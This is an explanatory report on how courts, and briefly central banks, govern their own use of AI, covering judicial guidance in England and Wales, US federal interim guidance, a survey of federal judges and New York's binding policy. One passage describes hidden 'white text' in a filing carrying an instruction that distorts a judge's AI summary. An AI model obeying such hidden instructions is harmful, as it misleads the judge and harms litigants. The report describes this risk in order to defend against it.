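# Who governs AI inside courts and central banks

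## What independence means, and how courts and central banks use AI

Courts and central banks are independent in that the government of the day may not dictate their most important decisions. A minister cannot tell a judge who should win a case, and in most rich countries a finance minister cannot tell the central bank where to set interest rates. Both institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks from typing up hearings to drafting judgments. Many also write the rules for their own use of AI (internal rule-making). How far outsiders may check those rules depends on what the independence protects.

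### Two kinds of independence

Decisional independence is a judge's freedom to decide a case without instruction from anyone, including other judges. If a man appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit, the minister whose department refused it may not pressure the judge, and neither may the president of the court, who ranks above the judge. A higher court can reverse the decision afterwards, in public and with reasons, but it cannot tell the judge beforehand how to decide. The United Nations' basic principles on the judiciary require judges to decide "without any restrictions, improper influences, inducements, pressures, threats or interferences". *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the General Assembly by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, applies that standard to AI.

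Institutional independence is the freedom of a court system or central bank to run its own affairs, such as staff, budget and technology, to the extent the law grants it. A judiciary that chooses its own case-management software, employs the people who maintain it and can switch it off has more of this freedom than one that takes whatever the justice ministry installs. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A judge working on a ministry's computer may still decide freely, and a judiciary that fully controls its own money can use it to pressure its members to conform.

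Central banks have institutional independence only for certain tasks. The usual argument for it is that a government facing an election is tempted to keep borrowing cheap and leave the inflation to its successor, so legislatures let officials whom ministers cannot easily dismiss set interest rates. In the United Kingdom, the government still sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank of England sets the rate meant to reach it. The argument does not apply to tasks such as running the payroll or buying software, where governments face no comparable temptation. The legal limits of this independence vary from bank to bank.

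Independent judges and central bankers have always had to account for their conduct, because voters cannot remove them and need some other check on them. Judges sit in public, give reasons, face appeals and answer for misconduct. Central bankers publish the reasoning behind their rate decisions and testify before legislatures, and the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. These duties do not let outsiders choose the outcome. The duty to give reasons matters most for courts, and AI can distort it. Satterthwaite relays a warning from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that a judge who has seen an AI's answer may end up explaining why she departed from it instead of why she decided as she did.

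### Three kinds of use

It helps to sort uses of AI by how close they come to the decision.

Administration is the work around a case, such as listing hearings, transcribing them and moving documents to the right desk. Courts in several countries use speech recognition to draft transcripts, which staff can correct faster than they could type them. In Spain, software in LexNET, the system through which lawyers file documents, picks out the names in each filing and completes the routing form that lawyers used to fill in field by field. The courts service in England and Wales, HMCTS (2026), lists transcription, search, case summaries and anonymisation among the uses it is exploring. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports a speech in which Sir Colin Birss, the senior judge who leads on AI there, explained how anonymisation works. The judge writes the judgment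 in the normal way, the tool suggests changes that would hide people's identities, and the judge accepts or rejects them.

Assisting a decision means giving the judge material to decide with, such as a translation, legal research or a case summary. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm the use of generative AI in a reported decision. According to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, the judge used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but made every evaluative judgment personally. These tools make mistakes. Translation is markedly weaker in languages with little text online, and research tools can invent cases, quotations or statutes. In a study Satterthwaite cites, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested specialist legal products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters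 and found false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The products have since changed, so the figures are better evidence that specialist tools need checking than of today's error rate.

Some tools shape the decision itself by drafting a judge's reasons or scoring a person. Bulgaria has a tool that generates draft judicial acts from binding case law, built on anonymised decisions that judges selected. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes software that some Chinese courts use to find similar cases and draft judgments. The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some American courts consult it in sentencing. In 2016, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind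 COMPAS disputed that way of measuring fairness.

Central banks' uses of AI follow the same order. Supervisors at the European Central Bank use a tool called Athena to search and compare documents about the banks they oversee, which is assistance. The bank's economists have also built a machine-learning model that forecasts inflation, which is very close to the decision on interest rates. Unlike a court judgment, an interest rate decision cannot be appealed.

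Courts are moving towards the decision end of this range. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a public list of court technology, and its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, most of them European. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 offer decision support, though many tools count in two categories. Earlier entries were mostly ordinary digitalisation. CEPEJ has received no report of a decision made without human supervision. But its information comes mainly from national correspondents, so it probably misses judges who quietly paste files into a chatbot.

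### Where the boundaries blur

Experts classify these tools differently. Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, distinguishes only between administrative uses and those that directly affect decisions. CEPEJ groups summaries with tools that calculate scales for sentencing and compensation. Ferrari and colleagues treat triage, the sorting of cases by urgency, as a core judicial function and case routing as management, whereas CEPEJ classifies both as workflow.

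The disagreement is reasonable, because sorting can decide a lot. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to speed up its admissibility checks, which determine whether the court hears an appeal. VICTOR does in seconds a job that takes a person 44 minutes on average. Even allocating cases to judges, which looks clerical, can be abused, since whoever controls it could send every case against the government to a sympathetic judge. Poland assigns judges with software whose source code the authorities have not published. In a single draw, the software gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. In 2025, a Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the system.

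Summaries blur the line in a less obvious way. Suppose a tenant's 400-page file includes a letter in which the landlord admits knowing about the damp. A tool condenses the file to a three-page summary that is accurate but omits the letter. The judge checks several of its statements against the originals, finds them correct and rules for the landlord. She made the decision herself, but the software determined what she had in front of her. Satterthwaite concludes that it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist from tools that interfere, and gives a second example, an AI edit for clarity that changes a judgment's legal meaning.

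The standard safeguard is human oversight, which requires a named person to review an AI output and stay responsible for the result. This works well for invented citations, because the judge can look the case up, but badly for omissions. To discover that the summary left out the letter, she has to read the 400 pages, and then the summary saves her no time. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestion more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. How much these weaknesses matter in practice is unknown. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool in use in the United Kingdom that examined whether the oversight was effective.

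Judges have always relied on clerks to condense files, and clerks miss letters too, which is a reason not to demand perfect summaries from AI. But a judge can ask her clerk what he left out and why, and his blind spots affect only one courtroom. An AI tool that tends to overlook a certain kind of evidence will do so in every court that uses it.

Some judges have concluded that the old definition of independence is too narrow. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss the problem in three essays in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association. Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence", a judge's real capacity to form her own view. Nobody instructed the judge in the tenant's case, so her decisional independence was intact in the classic sense, but not by Piñeiro Vilas's test.

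### Influence from outside, silence inside

If software can steer a decision without anyone giving an order, whoever supplies, owns or pays for it may have influence over the court.

Suppliers' influence is the hardest to see. A few companies dominate the market, so a court that has built its work around one product may find it costly to leave, and trade secrets can prevent judges from learning how the product was built or where it fails. Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official system since April 2025, so a flaw in it would reach all of them at once.

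Government ministries often own the computers that courts use. In England and Wales, the courts service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice. *England: Judges to test AI assistants* (Scottish Legal News) reports that the ministry plans to trial AI assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify Crown Court cases ready for trial. In *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, Rose (2026) reports that the minister Sarah Sackman has argued that courts cannot stay "stuck in the analogue age" while City law firms race ahead. The ministry evidently wants to clear a backlog, and these reports contain no sign that it wants to steer verdicts, but it is part of the government, which is on one side of every prosecution.

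Albania's courts use no AI, but in early 2026 the Prime Minister offered to have an "AI legal assistant" built for judges within about a year if they asked for one. According to Albania's entry in the CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by a Council of Europe body that represents judges, state IT agencies or contractors would design and run any such tool, and judges have had little or no say so far. The entry nonetheless treats independence as safe because judges would review and sign every output. As the tenant's case shows, that safeguard protects a judge much less from a tool that selects the evidence than from one that openly proposes an answer.

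Legislatures can protect or weaken independence through statutes and budgets. In 2019, France became the first country to outlaw the use of data analysis to predict how individual judges will rule, a ban that shields judges. A parliament could also require the use of a tool or refuse to fund a safer one.

Satterthwaite argues that judges themselves should decide whether courts adopt AI and which tools they use. This addresses the ministry's influence but leaves open who checks the judges. A court that has chosen a tool and told the public it is safe has little reason to announce that the tool failed. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 what assessment the government had made of AI in the courts, the justice minister, Levitt (2025), in *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*, began her answer by stating that the independent judiciary "have their own procedures and policies".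 That is constitutionally correct, but it referred the question back to the judiciary, which the questioner wanted someone to examine.

People outside the courts have little information about how courts' AI tools perform. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or development across the United Kingdom's justice system and found public evaluations for only a small minority. CEPEJ reports that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on what their court tools do. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44 per cent of people working in courts had used AI at work, while 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines. Errors may be rare, but nobody outside the courts can know, which is why Satterthwaite pairs judges' control over tools with a duty to publish key information about them.

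### Guidance, binding rules and five questions

Independent bodies write both guidance and binding rules on AI. Guidance is advice from a body's leadership that carries no penalty of its own. For example, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is intended to assist judges in England and Wales and offers "suggestions" for reducing risk. Breaching a binding rule can have formal consequences, such as discipline or suspension of a tool. Brazil's binding rules on court AI prohibit tools that predict reoffending from personality traits.

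Formal consequences are not automatic. In Spain, the judicial council (a body that administers or disciplines the judiciary and is separate from the courts that hear cases) opened proceedings against a judge who had drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and left his own questions in the text. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*, the proposed penalty was fifteen days' suspension and a fine of 501 euros, but the prosecutors asked the council to drop the case because they saw no disciplinary offence.

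Whether a control works depends on how strong the rule is, and also on who makes it, whom it binds, who can inspect, who learns of a failure, and who can impose a remedy.

In the tenant's case, senior judges, a judicial council or parliament might write the rule, and each has a different stake in the tool. A rule addressed to judges may not bind the clerk who ran the summary or the company that sold the software. Inspecting the tool requires access to it and its records, and many outside regulators have no power over a court acting in its judicial capacity (handling and deciding cases). The tenant learns of the failure only if the judgment or the court's records show that software prepared the summary, because otherwise she has no reason to look for the missing letter. If she does find out, an appeal court can set the judgment aside, but withdrawing the tool from other courtrooms is up to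 officials who cannot overturn her judgment.

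## England and Wales: guidance that advises judges

The senior judges of England and Wales have responded to AI mainly by advising their colleagues. They have issued three versions of a short guidance document. The official AI tools come through the Ministry of Justice and its courts agency.

### Three versions in two years

A group of judges from different parts of the court system wrote the first version, published in December 2023. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, backed it along with other senior judges. They called it the first step in a longer programme of work and described generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool", according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*. Both later versions keep that phrase.

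The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary included a section on Copilot Chat, which had just become available on judges' official devices, in the April 2025 version. The section assured judges that anything they entered while signed in to their official accounts would stay private. The same version advised judges who paid for an AI subscription to use it, because paid services were generally more secure than free ones.

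Six months later, that advice and the section on Copilot were gone. The judiciary published the current version, dated 8 October 2025, on 31 October. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) takes the quick replacement as a sign of how fast AI is developing. Four senior judges announced the new version in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), drawing attention to its fuller warnings about bias and invented material. It also covers "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot, such as white letters on a white page. A party could use white text to hide an instruction in a filing and distort the summary that the judge's software produces.

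A year later, this was still the latest version, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary confirmed in its separate *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026.

### Whom it covers

The guidance applies to all judges for whom the Lady Chief Justice or the Senior President of Tribunals is responsible. The Senior President leads the tribunal judges, who hear disputes over matters such as tax, benefits and immigration. The guidance also covers clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff, which matters because a clerk may well be the one who uses AI to produce a summary.

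The distribution list in *Tribunals leadership*, a government consultation paper, shows that the UK Supreme Court has its own president and that Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own heads of the judiciary. The guidance therefore does not cover the highest court that hears appeals from England and Wales. Scotland's courts service published its own approach to AI in April 2025 and, as Sargeant reports, was neither using AI for judicial decisions nor considering it. Northern Ireland's courts service works under a separate agreement with the region's Department of Justice, the *Northern Ireland Courts and Tribunals Service Framework Document* (2025). Some of the Senior President's judges sit in Scotland, so the boundary is not purely geographical.

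### The advice itself

The guidance is strictest about confidentiality. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's current text, a judge should enter only information that is already public into a public chatbot, and should treat anything she types there as published to the world. The senior judges reason that a chatbot company may use what one person types to answer another, so a detail from a closed family case could appear in a stranger's conversation. A judge who accidentally discloses confidential information should tell her leadership judge and the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary. If the disclosure includes personal data, she should also report a data incident.

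Judges must check whatever an AI tool gives them before they rely on it. A public chatbot produces the most probable sequence of words and does not look answers up in an authoritative database, and its answers about the law are often based on American or outdated material. The senior judges therefore do not recommend AI for legal research. A judge may use it to recall a case she would recognise, provided she then checks a proper legal source, but it is a poor way to find law she cannot verify herself.

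The guidance does not recommend AI for legal analysis either, because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That sentence is unchanged from the April 2025 version, but chatbots have improved greatly since. The better reason today is that judges are supposed to do their own reasoning. Sargeant reports that Sir Colin Birss has used Copilot to look for internal inconsistencies in draft judgments. The guidance does not list this task among either the recommended uses (summaries, presentations, emails and memos) or the discouraged ones.

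Judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name. The October version adds that they must always read the underlying documents. That requirement is the tenant's real protection, but a judge with a full day of hearings is constantly tempted to skim.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance provides for no audit of how judges use AI. Its main form of supervision is that judges should discuss with their staff the tools the staff use in working for them. Mistakes by the parties are easier to catch because opponents and judges read what parties file, while no opponent reads a judge's prompts. Sargeant cites a tracker that had recorded 64 UK cases of poor chatbot use by May 2026, 37 of them from people without a lawyer.

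A judge who pastes a confidential report into ChatGPT goes against the advice, but any consequence has to come from the general rules on judicial conduct or from data protection law. The guidance also does not set up an AI register listing the tools in use and their purposes, suppliers and approvals. The October version does not mention Copilot, so a litigant who reads it will not learn which chatbot the judge has on her laptop.

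The parties have no right to be told that a judge used AI. Judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This principle is old and sensible. Judges have never had to publish a clerk's memo or their own first draft, because what matters is the reasons in the judgment, which the losing side can appeal against. A duty to list every tool could also fill appeals with arguments about how the judge prepared. But the principle works less well when software has selected the material.

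Judges choose whether to disclose their use of AI. They had had Copilot for five months when the tax tribunal judge confirmed in September 2025 that he had used it. Hardly anyone may have used it on a case before then, or those who had may have seen no need to say so. In a later family case, Law Gazette reports, Judge Hesford used the judicial version of Copilot to turn her full ruling into a simplified summary and bullet points for parents with learning difficulties. She got all the parties to agree and labelled both versions as AI-generated.

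People who prepare evidence may soon face a stricter standard than judges. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, has recommended that anyone who uses AI to prepare witness statements or expert reports declare it to the court, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). There is a case for this difference, because the value of a witness statement depends on the words being the witness's own, whereas anyone can test a judge's reasons by reading them. But that test does not help the tenant, because the judge's reasons were sound and the problem was an incomplete file.

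### A courts service shared with the government

HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) belongs to the Ministry of Justice but operates as a partnership between the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of justice, and the two heads of the judiciary, one of whom is the Lord Chief Justice. In the *HMCTS framework document* (2014), the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice agreed not to intervene, directly or indirectly, in the agency's daily operations and left oversight to a board. HMCTS's *Our governance* currently lists thirteen board members, three of whom are judges. The others include the agency's executives, independent members and a senior official responsible for courts policy.

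The guidance reflects this dependence. If a clerk uses AI on a laptop from HMCTS or the ministry, the judge should make sure that an HMCTS service manager has approved it. The judge directs the clerk's work, but an official in a government agency decides whether the clerk may use the software. Security is a good reason for central approval, though the requirement also means that a judge cannot choose a different tool for her staff on her own.

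In November 2025 Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told MPs that judges, like the ministry's civil servants, had received secure versions of Copilot. She said the rollout had undergone a data protection impact assessment.

The position statement of October 2026, on how senior judges work with HMCTS and the ministry to adopt AI, gives judges more say over the tools. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access disabled. According to Scottish Legal News, a steering group under the lead AI judge must assess legal, ethical and security questions before a new product or use can go ahead, and it offers a route for raising concerns. AI must not determine the outcome of a case or replace the judge's own assessment of the evidence.

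That is closer to control than anything in the guidance, because the group can stop a tool before it reaches a courtroom. But the judge who leads on adopting AI also leads the vetting. The two documents also fit together awkwardly, because the guidance still explains how to switch off the chat history in ChatGPT and Google Gemini. A judge who reads only the guidance could conclude that careful use of a public chatbot is acceptable for judicial work.

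### Pilots in listing and in tribunals

Listing means deciding when and where a court hears a case, which judge takes it and how long it gets. The judiciary is responsible for listing, and ministers hope AI can help with it to reduce the backlog. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes, the number of waiting cases has risen from about 38,000 in 2019 to almost 80,000. In a February 2026 speech as Lord Chancellor, *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, Lammy announced a pilot of a listing assistant called J-AI. It would flag cases that need action from the court, estimate how long each will take and find room for extra ones. If the pilot succeeds, the government wants a national rollout as soon as possible. The Lady Chief Justice has also told a House of Lords committee that AI could identify cases ready for trial, according to the Law Gazette article *The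 lady chief justice says she expects 'enormous opportunities'*.

Mistakes in such a tool would be hard to spot. If it routinely underestimated the length of trials that need an interpreter, those trials would overrun and the court would postpone the cases behind them, but each postponement would look like ordinary bad luck. No judgment would record the cause, so an appeal court would have nothing to examine.

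An MP asked what the ministry was doing to prevent listing errors. Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, replied that staff retained oversight in pilots at courts such as Preston and Isleworth, and that evaluating the pilots would inform safeguards for any wider use. Although listing is a task for judges, the processes she promised for finding and correcting errors would follow the responsible AI principles of HMCTS, a government agency.

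Some judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber are piloting a transcription tool that helps them prepare notes and write remarks, Lammy said. He said legal advisers and district judges in the magistrates' courts are also testing AI that transcribes material and summarises their judgments. The tribunal tool uses the same technology as Justice Transcribe, which the ministry developed for probation officers and which has saved them more than 25,000 hours, according to Lammy. After the tribunal trial, the ministry will consider extending the tool to other courts and tribunals, Law Gazette reports.

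Hours saved in probation interviews are a poor guide to how the tool will perform in an asylum appeal. Sargeant notes that speech recognition can fabricate content and may handle some accents less reliably than others. Many asylum appellants speak accented English or rely on an interpreter, and their credibility can depend on a small inconsistency in their account. If the transcript introduces that inconsistency, a judge who trusts the transcript may hold the error against them.

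Officials want the ministry's planned assistants for Crown Court judges to research legal precedents, a use of AI that the senior judges' guidance does not recommend. The plan and the guidance are compatible if the assistants draw on reliable legal sources. Sargeant found evidence that specialist legal models are more reliable than general ones on UK legal tasks, but also that UK justice bodies have mostly deployed general-purpose commercial models. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, responded to the plan by calling for clear guidance on safe use, Scottish Legal News reports.

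### Quick advice, slow evidence

Advice is easy to revise, which is useful when the technology changes this fast. The senior judges dropped their recommendation of paid subscriptions within six months by issuing a new text, whereas correcting a statute would have taken another statute. Advice also puts little pressure on a judge's decisions. If breaking an AI rule could lead to discipline, a senior judge who disliked a colleague's rulings might complain about her use of a chatbot instead.

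The first advantage depends on senior judges using it, but they did not change the guidance in the year after October 2025, while ministers announced J-AI and the Crown Court assistants.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* reports that Sargeant, whose review the foundation commissioned, found no study of what happened to anyone whose case went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting. Evaluators have mostly asked staff how much time they saved and whether they liked the results, or tested narrow tasks in controlled conditions. She warns that findings can be too optimistic when the organisation running or selling a tool also evaluates it. Early research on public attitudes suggests that even limited AI assistance in tribunals may make people feel they have been treated less fairly.

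Her review concentrates on civil, family and administrative justice, so it applies less directly to Crown Court listing. Missing evidence also does not prove harm, and delay is certainly harming people now. That is a good argument for running pilots, but a weak one for a national rollout before independent researchers have examined the results.

Judicial independence does not prevent that research. Publishing a list of the tools on judges' laptops would not interfere with their decisions, nor would independently testing whether the software transcribes asylum seekers' speech incorrectly, though a rule on how a judge must weigh a summary might. The senior judges could arrange both measures and keep the guidance advisory.

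## United States: interim federal guidance and local rules

Federal judges in the United States are subject to AI rules from several bodies, and some of those rules are not public, whereas judges in England and Wales share one published guidance document. The federal courts handle matters such as bankruptcies, federal crimes and disputes over national law. The states have their own courts, which employ most of the country's judges and make their own rules on AI.

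### Who can make rules for federal courts

The Judicial Conference of the United States makes national policy for the federal courts. The Chief Justice presides, and the members are the chief judges of the thirteen appeals courts, a trial judge from each of the twelve regional circuits (the areas that most appeals courts serve) and the chief judge of the Court of International Trade. Only judges belong to it, though the Attorney General and several members of Congress spoke at its September 2025 meeting. Committees of judges prepare its decisions.

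The Conference has more control over the courts' technology than judges in England and Wales do. At the same September meeting, the Judicial Conference of the United States (2025) approved an update to a long-range plan that determines how the judiciary spends its IT money. Congress approves the budget, but no government department runs the judges' software.

The Conference can also propose changes to the rules of procedure and evidence, which go to the Supreme Court and then, under the Rules Enabling Act, to Congress. Those rules cover what happens in a case, such as what evidence a jury may hear.

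The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts provides central services and supports the Conference. Its director, Judge Robert Conrad, is also the Conference's secretary.

Federal trials take place in 94 district courts. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each district is responsible for its own policy on AI use. The appeals courts also choose their own tools. Each judge decides how the law clerks and assistants in her own office, or chambers, may use AI.

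### The guidance of July 2025

In 2025 Conrad set up an advisory task force on AI, with judges, court managers, IT specialists and chambers staff from every type of federal court. On 31 July it sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary. The public learned its contents from Conrad's October letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose chairman had been asking about AI errors in orders that Judges Neals and Wingate had withdrawn.

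According to the letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance consists of general, non-technical suggestions. It allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also says they should review and independently verify everything an AI tool produces. People who use AI remain accountable for the work, as do those who approve its use, whereas the English guidance stresses the judge's personal responsibility.

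The task force recommended that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, in light of their ethical duties, local rules, confidentiality and the integrity of the judiciary. It did not tell them to disclose it, so a judge who considers the question and decides not to disclose has followed the guidance.

Local courts approve the AI tools. The task force encouraged them to consider defining which tasks people may use each tool for, but no rule requires them to.

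The Administrative Office has not published the guidance. Conrad's letter describes the text, but he enclosed only the two judges' replies. FedScoop, which published *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, asked for a copy, but a judiciary spokesperson declined to share one. Outsiders therefore depend on the summary that Conrad, the head of the Administrative Office, wrote for senators during an awkward inquiry. Even if the summary is accurate, it may omit an exception that would matter to a litigant.

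Courts have good reason to keep some internal advice secret, such as details of how they protect their networks, but that reason is weak for a text that Conrad himself called non-technical. Senior judges in England and Wales have published all three versions of their guidance, and nobody has gained power over their decisions as a result.

### No permanent policy yet

The task force intended its guidance to last only until it could develop something more permanent. In September 2026, more than a year later, it was still working on the replacement.

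When the Judicial Conference met in March 2026, its committees were considering Conrad's narrower question of whether courts should switch on the generative AI features that suppliers have added to the legal research products the judiciary buys. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) reported that its committee on court administration would decide after hearing from five other committees, including those on the budget, information technology and judges' codes of conduct. The budget committee had discussed the features' long-term cost.

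This purchasing decision could affect judges more than the guidance does, because judges can disregard the guidance's suggestions but cannot use a feature that the courts' contract leaves switched off. Once the feature is on, even judges who have never thought about AI policy will see an AI answer at the top of their search results.

Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who chairs the task force, described its progress after the Conference's September 2026 meeting. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's account of a Reuters report, the 24 members had identified more than 60 issues, ranging from information security to the work of probation officers and public defenders, and had made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. Thomas said more recommendations could follow within a year, and the Conference would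 then consider them.

Individual courts are already using AI. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49 per cent of the court's appeals in the previous year, often by hand. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formal requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit explained that the software flags defects but does not reject appeals. The clerk's office then asks the person to correct and refile the document.

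Sutton's safeguard works for the formal checks, because anyone the software wrongly flags will hear about it and can object. It would not help with the transcription of handwritten appeals. If the software misses the word "not", the judge reads a different argument from the one the appellant made, and the appellant may never find out. Somebody has to compare the typed version with the original, at least in the passages that matter.

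The effort to write formal rules on AI in evidence has gone less well. In August 2025 a committee of the Conference published a proposed Rule 707, which would set standards for machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness. Its advisers were also considering whether the rules on authenticity could cope with deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound that look real). *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the advisers put off action to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organise a symposium. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project because they were worried about the burden on litigators and could not settle how to define AI. The proposed rule would govern what parties bring to court, so shelving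 it would not change what judges may do in chambers.

### What judges told researchers

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges' own use of AI, from a survey carried out with the New York City Bar Association. The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges of four types. Bankruptcy judges handle insolvencies, magistrate judges take on preliminary matters and smaller cases for the district courts, district judges run the main trials, and appeals judges review the results. In December 2025 the researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges, with each type represented in proportion, and received 112 responses, a rate of 22.3 per cent. Judge Rodriguez, one of the paper's five authors, is an enthusiast for the technology, but the university researchers removed identifying details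 before he saw any answers.

About 62 per cent of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. Another 19.6 per cent used one monthly and 19.6 per cent rarely, while 38.4 per cent had never used one.

| Type of judge | Sampled | Replied | Use AI weekly or daily | Never use AI | Formally prohibit it in chambers | No official chambers policy |
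|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 32.2% | 35.5% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 21.9% | 37.5% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 13.9% | 46.5% | 26.2% | 14.3% |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | too few | too few | too few | too few |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.4% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 24.1% |

Thirty per cent of judges used AI for legal research, the most common task, and 15.5 per cent used it to review documents, the second most common. Few used it for drafting, editing or decisions. Two judges had used it to draft documents for filing in a case, three to edit such documents, and five to inform a decision. Two ticked "make decisions", but the published answers do not show what they meant.

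Judges reported slightly higher use among their staff, with almost 40 per cent saying that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. This is probably an underestimate, because judges were reporting on other people's habits and some said they did not know. In one chambers, a law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague that a tool made up a witness when summarising a transcript.

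Of the judges, 7.4 per cent permitted and encouraged AI in chambers, another 25.9 per cent permitted it, and 20.4 per cent formally prohibited it, so a little over half had clearly allowed or banned it. A further 17.6 per cent discouraged it without a formal ban, almost a quarter had no official policy, and the few remaining judges had no staff.

The judges' comments suggest that even those categories are unreliable. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research. Another who chose "no official policy" does not allow staff to draft court documents or analyse the law with AI, which is stricter than some of the official policies. A litigant who learned which category her judge chose would still not know what the judge allows.

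Access to tools was just as uneven. Judges used Westlaw's AI research feature most, with 38.4 per cent using it at least occasionally, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6 per cent. Yet three months later the Conference's committees were still discussing whether to enable AI in legal research products across the judiciary. Some judges had evidently had access through trials or pilots, while one wrote that approved tools in the judiciary were "basically nil". About 61 per cent said that court administrators had not offered them training, or that they were not sure.

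These figures may not apply to all federal judges. With 112 replies, random error alone could move a result near 50 per cent by nine points in either direction. The 390 judges who did not answer are a larger source of uncertainty, because judges interested in AI may have been keener to reply, or those who use it may have preferred to keep quiet. If none of the 390 had ever used an AI tool, the share of users in the sample would be 14 per cent instead of 62. That is very unlikely, but the missing replies are a reason to be careful with Law360's statement that more than half the country's federal judges are at least experimenting with AI.

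Some of the answers also contradict each other. Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly, later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Perhaps they do not think of a search feature inside Westlaw as AI. If so, a rule that simply required judges to disclose their "use of AI" would miss some of the most common uses.

### New York and other states

New York's court leaders were more directive, and they published their policy. Joseph Zayas, the state's Chief Administrative Judge, formed a committee on AI in April 2024. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced the interim policy on 10 October 2025, less than two weeks before Conrad described the federal guidance to the Senate.

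The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) binds every judge and every other employee of the state's court system. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025), it applies to all devices the courts own and to court work on any other device, such as a judge's own tablet. The policy sets out "mandatory requirements and restrictions", whereas the federal task force made suggestions.

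Judges and staff in New York's courts may use only approved generative AI products. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in October 2025 these included Microsoft 365 Copilot, its chat version, Microsoft's Azure AI services and the business versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Nobody may upload confidential information to a generative AI program unless it runs on a private model, meaning one that does not share the courts' data. Confidential information includes personal details and documents filed in cases. This rule is stricter than the English guidance, which lets judges enter information that is already public into a public chatbot.

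The policy also makes AI training compulsory, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). But in June 2026 a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judiciaries, told Law360 that the centre knew of no state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judges. Either the centre had overlooked New York, or it did not count the state's general requirement as training for judges in particular.

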